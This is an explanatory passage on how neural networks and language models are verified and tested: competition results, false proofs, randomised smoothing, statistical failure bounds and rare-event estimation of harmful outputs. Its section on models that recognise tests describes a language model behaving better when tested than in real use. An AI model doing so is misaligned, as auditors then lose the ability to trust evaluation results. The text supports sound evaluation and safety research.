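The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Another set contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, and the two leading tools decided 20 of its 21 problems. These networks have only five inputs, and each property confines those inputs to small ranges.

The two vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16, but they are harder to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes their outputs harder to bound than those of ReLU networks. To make verification feasible, the proposers used only two or three layers and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each of 200 images, the property allows every colour value to change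 by 1/255 of its range, a single step of brightness. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these properties in the 100 seconds allowed and left 77 undecided.

No tool produced a proof for any of the 45 problems in a set about traffic signs, which covers nine images with five sizes of permitted change each. The networks have weights of only +1 or −1, which suits the limited computers in cars. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the problems. An auditor of these networks could demonstrate many failures but could not certify any image, even for the smallest change.

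Properties can be much broader when a network has few inputs. One set of 12 problems covers controllers for systems with two to six state variables, and each property must hold for every state within fixed bounds. Three tools decided all 12, proving six and finding violations in the other six. Another 80 problems test whether the controller of a small drone keeps it stable. The two leading tools decided all 80 and proved stability in 68. These problems use a second neural network, trained to approximate the drone's motion, in place of the actual physics, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

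The property tested on the sentence classifiers may not match what people care about. The researchers wanted the classification to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, for example a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. They generated reworded versions, converted each into 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contains them all. The property requires the network to classify every point in that box the same way. It failed in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and these would not matter to a user. Even when the property is proved, someone may still reword the sentence in a way that falls outside the box.

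### 832 machine-hours without a verdict

A researcher ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify as well as accurate, an approach called certified training. The researcher checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 832 machine-hours, or 35 days on one machine, without producing a verdict.

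The table gives the share of images proved robust, counting only correctly classified images, and the range in which the true share must lie. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. With a change of 2/255, each colour value can move by up to two of its 255 steps.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Undecided | Possible range of robust images |
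|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

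These ranges hold if Ladner and colleagues counted an image as proved robust only when the tool completed the proof. That is the usual convention in this field, but they do not state how they counted timeouts. If they included timeouts in the proved share, the range for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 would be 45.95% to 60.28%.

Under the usual convention, the 10,000 images for that network fall into four groups. The network misclassifies 1,463 of them without any change. For another 1,076, the tool found a permitted change that leads to an error. The tool proved 6,028 robust and left the remaining 1,433 undecided. The undecided images alone took almost 400 machine-hours.

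The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the results don't show which network is more robust in any of them. The standard CIFAR-10 network has a higher proved share than the wide one at 2/255, 66.04% to 60.28%, but the wide network could still be more robust if most of the undecided images are robust. An auditor can say that the standard network has the higher guaranteed minimum. A developer who expects an audit might choose it for that reason, even though it is slightly less accurate on unchanged images.

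Like the aircraft properties that Reluplex left undecided, the undecided images may include some violations. The contest includes 60 problems from these six networks, including 18 that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60. Vibecheck decided fewer, but in about four seconds it found a counterexample to one problem that α,β-CROWN had left undecided. Running a second tool for a few seconds can therefore achieve more than giving the first one extra time. Every tool left the same 21 problems undecided. The researcher who proposed the set concludes that better training methods have limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees on a reasonable budget.

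### When "proved" is wrong

The contest recorded 1,135 wrong verdicts in the main track. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of them because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT ten, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none.

These totals combine two kinds of error. A false proof could lead an auditor to rely on an unsafe network, while a reported violation with a missing or invalid counterexample causes only a false alarm. α,β-CROWN's single error was almost certainly a false alarm, since the organisers would have needed a valid counterexample to reject a proof, and no tool produced one for that problem.

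The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools give conflicting answers, they run the reported counterexample through the network, and if it is valid, every tool that answered "proved" loses points. If no tool submits a valid counterexample, "proved" stands without any tool having to show its proof. The penalty of 150 points therefore deters false proofs only where another tool can find the counterexample.

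SobolBox shows what can pass under this rule. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can reach, and returns "proved" if none of those outputs breaks the property. The check is partial, and SobolBox's developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The contest still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the published totals do not count verdicts from that method separately.

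ACT came tenth overall but reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The proposers had already removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found an error, and no tool in the contest found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. A program that always printed "proved" would have received the same score. ACT may have a better method for transformers or a bug, and the contest results can't be used to determine which.

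### Planted counterexamples and known answers

One way to catch false proofs is to set problems with known answers. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench for this purpose. It contains artificial problems, many with a planted counterexample that standard attacks are unlikely to find. These attacks start from an input and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that brings the network closest to an error.

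In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples among the 60 SoundnessBench problems, Vibecheck found 39, and PyRAT found seven. SuperSimple, which relies on the standard attack, found none. A tester who used only that attack would have missed all 45. Because the counterexamples were planted, these results do not show how often this happens with ordinary networks, but they do show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this set, all on problems with a real counterexample.

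Another set translates 100 random logic puzzles into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did when they argued that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the proposer knows which ones. Four tools solved all 100, and α,β-CROWN usually needed about a second or less, so puzzles of this size are evidently fairly easy, even though this type of puzzle is hard in the worst case. SuperSimple got 14 wrong. The organisers plan to explore using known answers to judge verdicts directly, which would expose a false proof even when no other tool finds the counterexample.

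### Rounding errors and tolerance

Rounding can also lead a verifier to a false proof. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common on graphics processors hold about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If similar errors accumulate while a verifier computes an upper bound, the bound may be slightly too low, and the verifier may declare a false property proved.

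Developers can prevent this by rounding every bound outwards, so that rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. PyRAT's developers say its results remain sound despite rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not extend this claim to graphics processors. PyRAT ran on ordinary processors in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but moved to a machine with a graphics processor in 2026. It had no recorded errors that year, but an auditor who needs the stronger guarantee may have to accept a slower run on an ordinary processor.

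Rounding also affects counterexamples. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one that allowed a small tolerance and one that did not, and the rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place.

A tolerance can make a true property look false. In the earlier two-neuron network, y is the absolute value of x, so y is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1. If the organisers allow the input to exceed these limits slightly, a tool can submit x = 1.00005, which gives y = 1.00005. The organisers would then have both a proof of the property and an accepted counterexample to it.

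For 2026, the organisers no longer allow any tolerance on the input. To make judgments repeatable, they run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample does not refute other tools' proofs. Two tools can therefore still earn full points for opposite answers when an output lies very close to the limit. An auditor can avoid most of these conflicts by requiring a margin, for example a proof that y stays below 0.99 when the real limit is 1.

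### Evidence that another program can check

The organisers' long-term goal is to require a checkable proof with every verdict of "proved". An independent program could then confirm the verdict, so nobody would have to trust the verifier. The organisers could also penalise an error without waiting for a rival to find it.

Verifiers for ordinary programs already face a requirement of this kind. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), held for the fifteenth time in 2026, tests tools on programs in languages such as C and Java. It allows 15 minutes of processor time per task, several times the average in VNN-COMP. Its penalties are proportionally similar to VNN-COMP's. A correct proof earns two points and a false one loses 32, while a correctly reported bug earns one point and a false alarm loses 16. For both proofs and bug reports, a guess raises a tool's expected score only if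 it has at least a 94% chance of being right.

The main difference is in the evidence. In SV-COMP, a tool has to support its verdict with a file called a witness, which separate validation tools then check. A witness for a bug describes a path through the program that leads to it. A witness for a proof can list invariants, facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, which the validator uses to reconstruct the proof. A single invariant may cover millions of passes, so a short witness can support a very general claim, but a proof from a neural network verifier may have to cover thousands of regions one by one.

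## Buying a statistical guarantee with samples

When a proof would take too much computation, a tester can run the network many times, count the results and calculate a bound on how often it fails. The bound is a statistical guarantee that holds with a stated confidence, provided the samples come from the stated distribution. In 2019, sampling was the only approach anyone had shown to work for certifying ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Testers use much the same arithmetic for aircraft software and language models, where its limits are more severe.

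### Votes among noisy copies

For images, the method is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to turn any image classifier into a "smoothed" one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The original network classifies each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common category.

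Let p be the probability that the original network puts a noisy copy in the winning category. Now suppose someone changes the image by a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. If d is small, the noisy copies of the changed image look much like those of the original, so the vote cannot shift far. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest possible shift for any classifier with the same p. In this worst case, a flat boundary separates the winning category from the rest, and the change moves the image straight towards it. The winner's share of the vote then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The winner keeps more than half the votes as long as d is smaller than

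R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because some classifier with the same p would fail just outside R.

For a large network, nobody can calculate p exactly either, so the researchers estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning category, then counted how many of 100,000 new copies the network put in that category. From the count they calculated a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence and put it into the formula. If the network classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as "dog", the lower bound is about 0.989, which gives a radius of about 2.29σ. If the bound is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains.

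The formula does not depend on the network's size or design, so Cohen and colleagues could certify a 50-layer ImageNet classifier when exact verifiers had not gone beyond networks with about 100,000 neurons. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images with σ = 0.25, and to a radius of 3 on 12% with σ = 1. On this scale, a change of size 1 could move one colour value across its entire range, or 1,000 values by 8 of their 255 steps. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an image, it would move each by less than one step.

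These certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original network has no guarantee. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an auditor who certifies 10,000 images should allow for as many as ten false certificates and won't know which ones they are.

### What a larger radius costs

The number of samples limits the radius even when every noisy copy gets the same vote. If the winning category has probability p, it wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. The lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ equals the accepted risk of error, 0.001, which gives 0.001^(1/n). The table shows the radius this bound allows. Cohen and colleagues measured 110 seconds for 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image on a graphics processor of the time, and the other times scale from that.

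| Noisy copies, all with the same vote | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 18 minutes |

Even a classifier that gave the same answer for every image would get a certified radius of only 3.81σ from 100,000 copies. Using a million copies takes ten times the computation and extends the radius by about 14%. A tester can raise the limit by adding stronger noise (a larger σ), but that hides more of the picture. The smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of unchanged images with σ = 0.25 and on 44% with σ = 1.

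Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, because the procedure starts from scratch for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes sampling as an obstacle to using the method on large datasets and networks. It lists several attempts to reduce the computation. Some researchers adjust the number of samples as they go or use more efficient confidence intervals. Others train a second network to predict the vote count, which is faster but gives no formal guarantee.

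*RRISE* also trains a network to predict the votes, but calibrates the predictions once on a set of images, which restores a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reports that smoothing still scales to larger datasets and models than exact verification, and proposes a substitute certificate that takes less computation. That certificate's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over images and not for each one.

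Calibration makes the guarantee less secure in another way. In the original method, the tester generates the noise, so the samples are certain to come from the stated distribution. A calibrated method also requires future images to resemble the calibration images, which the tester cannot ensure.

### Three divided by the number of trials

A tester can calculate a similar bound for any system that can be run repeatedly. Let q be the probability that the system fails in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%:

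(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. To claim a failure rate below one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 4.7 billion trials.

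The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the system is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this kind of confidence with Bayesian confidence, which treats the failure rate as uncertain. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution for the rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

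The requirement that engineers quote most often for critical systems on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such equipment is so expensive that test budgets rarely cover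 more than ten copies.

Fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because frequent faults show up first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted trends to test data from six programs and extrapolated to the required reliability. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software, so a developer who updates a model can no longer use earlier tests to support the claim.

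Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The assessor must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more. They accused the aviation software standard of the time, a predecessor of DO-178C, of requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

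### Prior evidence, faster tests and simulation

Assessors usually start with some opinion, and good prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing they need. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such evidence without overstating it. The assessor specifies only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that strong prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for a self-driving car to a feasible level.

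Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no faults, but doesn't know how often it would fail if it had any. The least favourable assumption is that a faulty system fails only slightly more often than the target allows, because testing is least likely to expose such a system. Under that assumption, the assessor needs about 750 million trials without a failure, instead of three billion, to become 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a billion. An assessor who starts out 50% sure that there are no faults needs 2.9 billion, and one who starts out 95% sure needs none. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the assessor's initial belief, which the assessor has to justify.

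That is difficult for new software. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n previous projects. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. They expected a combination of test results, track record and other evidence to support somewhat stronger claims, but not to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

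More recent work tries to make better use of data from real operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying evidence gathered before a software change to the new version, under assumptions about what the change improved. It also describes staged deployment, which starts with a small fleet to limit the initial risk, then uses that fleet's safe operation to support a stronger prediction.

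Accelerated testing works well for systems that receive few inputs in normal use. If a system gets one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to about 16 months. A flight-control computer takes at least ten inputs per second, so testing at that speed would save no time. The tester must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

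Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but say that errors in the simulator or in the program that judges the answers can now matter more than the number of trials. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The lowest failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the other evidence and how much testing the budget allows.

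*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of robots and self-driving cars prove that the risk is below a set threshold instead of proving safety in every situation. The paper warns that ordinary simulation can severely underestimate the risk, because the simulated world differs from the real one. Tests on real roads avoid this problem but are slow, expensive and dangerous.

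### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Language models are much easier to test than aircraft, but people use them far more. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Three million trials without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of one in a million, which at that volume still allows 2,500 failures a day.

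A model's answer also varies from one attempt to the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Another AI model judged the answers, and even a very accurate judge can inflate such results. If a judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests whose sampled answers were all harmless.

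Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures in sets of queries larger than the test. They measure each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour (its "elicitation probability") and extrapolate from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method predicts the same proportional drop with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

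The researchers tested this on Claude models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

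In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

These forecasts could help a developer decide where to look for problems, but they are not statistical guarantees. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound with known confidence, while the forecasts depend on a trend continuing and have no stated margin of error. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating the millions or billions of queries needed to check larger ones would have cost too much.

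### Making rare failures more frequent

Measuring a very low elicitation probability requires sampling many answers to the same query. Importance sampling can reduce the number needed. The tester builds an altered model that fails more often, samples from it, and weights each failure to correct for the alteration. If the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the altered model gives it once in 100, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

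Angell and colleagues create the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations towards harmful answers. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, which is too few to confirm much lower probabilities.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For an event that rare, plain sampling would need about 100 billion answers to get within roughly 10%. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far it departed from the original. Most of their 319 test events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short text, because they could calculate those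 probabilities accurately by another method. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from the trained copy were usually enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of about 15.

The training requires 38,400 generated texts for each such event. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method still needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling. For a more common event, three words in a set order with a probability of 0.26%, it needed about 59 times more computation than plain sampling. The researchers used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters because checking the estimates took so many samples.

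Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If an agent could delete a database in two ways and training makes only one of them more frequent, the samples may contain no examples of the other. The estimate then looks stable but is too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot recover routes that the training misses. An auditor could use a high estimate as evidence of danger but should be careful about inferring safety from a low one.

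Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel with the original model instead of the altered one. They pause at intervals to copy partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drop some of the others and adjust the weights so that the total stays the same. They prove that the estimate is correct on average even if they misjudge which answers are promising, although a single run can still miss the event and return zero.

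### When the model recognises the test

All these methods for measuring failure rates assume that the test inputs resemble those in real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the reliability of ordinary software depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer from a language model by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

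A developer can reduce the mismatch between testing and use by testing on past conversations. However, language models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that does so may behave better than it would in use, which may be why all the trials are clean.

Suppose the model behaves differently in 1% of real situations because it does not take them for tests. Clean tests provide no information about the failure rate in those situations, which could be as high as 100%. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then about

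0.99 × 3/n + 0.01,

which stays above 1% however many tests the auditor runs. If the model can tell every test from real use, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in use at all. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it estimates how often the model fails on the test prompt.

To get a bound that applies to real use, an auditor needs either samples from real use or evidence that the model cannot distinguish it from a test. Jones and colleagues suggest extending their forecasts to live monitoring, which would make the forecasts less vulnerable to changes in the queries. But the auditor would then learn about some failures only after they had affected users.

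## How far proofs reach into transformers

A model cannot evade a proof by recognising a test, because the verifier works from the network's weights and covers every input in the specification. However, language models are transformers, and even for the competition's small vision transformers, the best tool failed on more than a third of the properties.

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the first part of a typical layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a score for every token it can access, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of values taken from those tokens. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP),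 is a small ordinary network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

Attention is awkward to verify because a head computes each score by multiplying numbers from one token by numbers from another, then multiplies the values by the resulting weights. If the input can vary, all of these quantities vary together.

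### Proving that a network finds the largest number

One way to reduce the computation such a proof needs is to work out how the network does its task and use that knowledge to skip cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, differing only in their random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs.

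The team wanted a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy over all these inputs, which is a much broader property than robustness around a single image. It is also easy to specify, because the largest of four numbers is unambiguous. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each pairing a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the program needs.

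The simplest strategy is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows exponentially with input length, and the team had enough compute only for inputs of up to four numbers.

A "cubic" strategy, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the attention head outputs a weighted average. With the input 50, 12, 31, 7, for example, if the network is right when the two middle numbers are both 12, when they are both 31, and in a few similar cases, it must also be right on the original input. If it fails any of these checks, the proof counts the original input as an error, even though the network may get it right.

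The table gives results for these two strategies and five shorter ones, averaged over the 151 networks. The team rounded the operation counts to powers of two.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for linked terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
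| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Quadratic treatment of attention and direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |
| Simplified direct path, with crude error bounds | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than the exhaustive one, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. For an input of ten numbers instead of four, the growth formulas imply that the cubic proof would take about six times as much work and the exhaustive one about 170 billion times as much. Reducing the cubic proof's work by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee to at most 70.2%. The guarantee in the last row covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

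### Why an explanation shortens a proof

To shorten the proofs below cubic length, the team needed to know how the networks find the largest number. On average, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, almost regardless of their order. A number ten below the largest therefore gets about 1/230,000 of the largest number's weight. The head then copies whatever it gives weight to.

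The sub-cubic proofs use this fact to treat all numbers well below the largest as one group. If the network still gives the right answer under the worst effect that any member of the group could have, the proofs don't need to check each member individually. This loses little accuracy because these numbers barely affect the output. A researcher who did not know the mechanism would have no reason to choose this group, and an arbitrary group would give a much worse bound.

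Knowing the mechanism also helps identify which terms to bound together. Suppose a score is the sum of −10y and 10y + e, where y lies between 0 and 1 and e between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum never falls below −0.1. If a proof minimizes each part separately, it uses y = 1 in the first and y = 0 in the second, and gets −10.1. Moving the 10y into the first part before taking the minima gives −0.1. Interval bounds failed on the two-neuron network for the same reason. In the sub-cubic proofs, regrouping terms this way raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

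Gross and colleagues also estimated how much each proof left unexplained, by counting the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The count was about a billion for the exhaustive proof, 16,000 for the cubic one and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. Shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely.

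### How small errors add up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly. The attention scores in these networks form a 64 × 64 table, and a single pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise, but a proof has to assume it takes whatever form would hurt accuracy most.

If 100 unexplained terms of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 10. The problem gets worse when the terms pass through several steps. The score table is the product of four matrices, and the team tried to simplify each one separately. Each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid this, but it requires the computation that the shortcut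 was supposed to save.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the noise does not build up. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates would not be sound, because they could fail on atypical inputs, which an attacker may look for.

### From arithmetic to small language models

Later work extended compact proofs to networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and to the broader class of group operations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that on group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. Researchers were still working on tasks with exact answers and writing a proof by hand for each kind of network and task.

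*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate this step for language models. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's activity at many layers with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features.

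The proof starts from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model's final activity, which is easy to compare with the right answer. It then bounds how far the reconstruction can lie from the real activity, one layer at a time. If a layer can enlarge an incoming error by a factor of at most K and adds a new error e, the bound after that layer is

new bound = K × old bound + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound grows from 0.01 after one layer to 10.23 after ten.

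Much of the new error arises because the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature affected it. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for 30% of the total effect on average. The researchers trained crosscoders that raise this to 80%, but with a 20% larger reconstruction error. The method can now give a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model is still too loose to be informative. The researchers found a similar trade-off in crosscoders trained on the Pythia family of language models, across a thousandfold range of sizes, but they did not prove anything about those models.

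Even a tight bound would have limited value to a safety auditor, because it would only prove that the model predicts well on its training data. Anyone with the data can establish that exactly by running the model on all of it. The proof also would not cover a new prompt, because a collection of stories, unlike the data in the largest-number task, doesn't include every possible input.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) makes narrower claims that a solver can check. The method takes one behaviour, a finite set of inputs and a few candidate answers, then extracts the part of the transformer responsible for the behaviour. The solver can then check, for example, whether a connection in that part is necessary for the behaviour. Such a proof is exact but covers only the chosen inputs.

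### Bounding GPT-2 directly

Other researchers skip the explanation and pass a whole set of inputs through the network. Many use zonotopes, which are sets of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how this works for language models. The verifier passes the set through each linear step exactly. At other steps, it uses a straight-line approximation and enlarges the set to cover the error. The method is sound but incomplete, meaning that any property it proves is true, but it can fail to prove some true properties.

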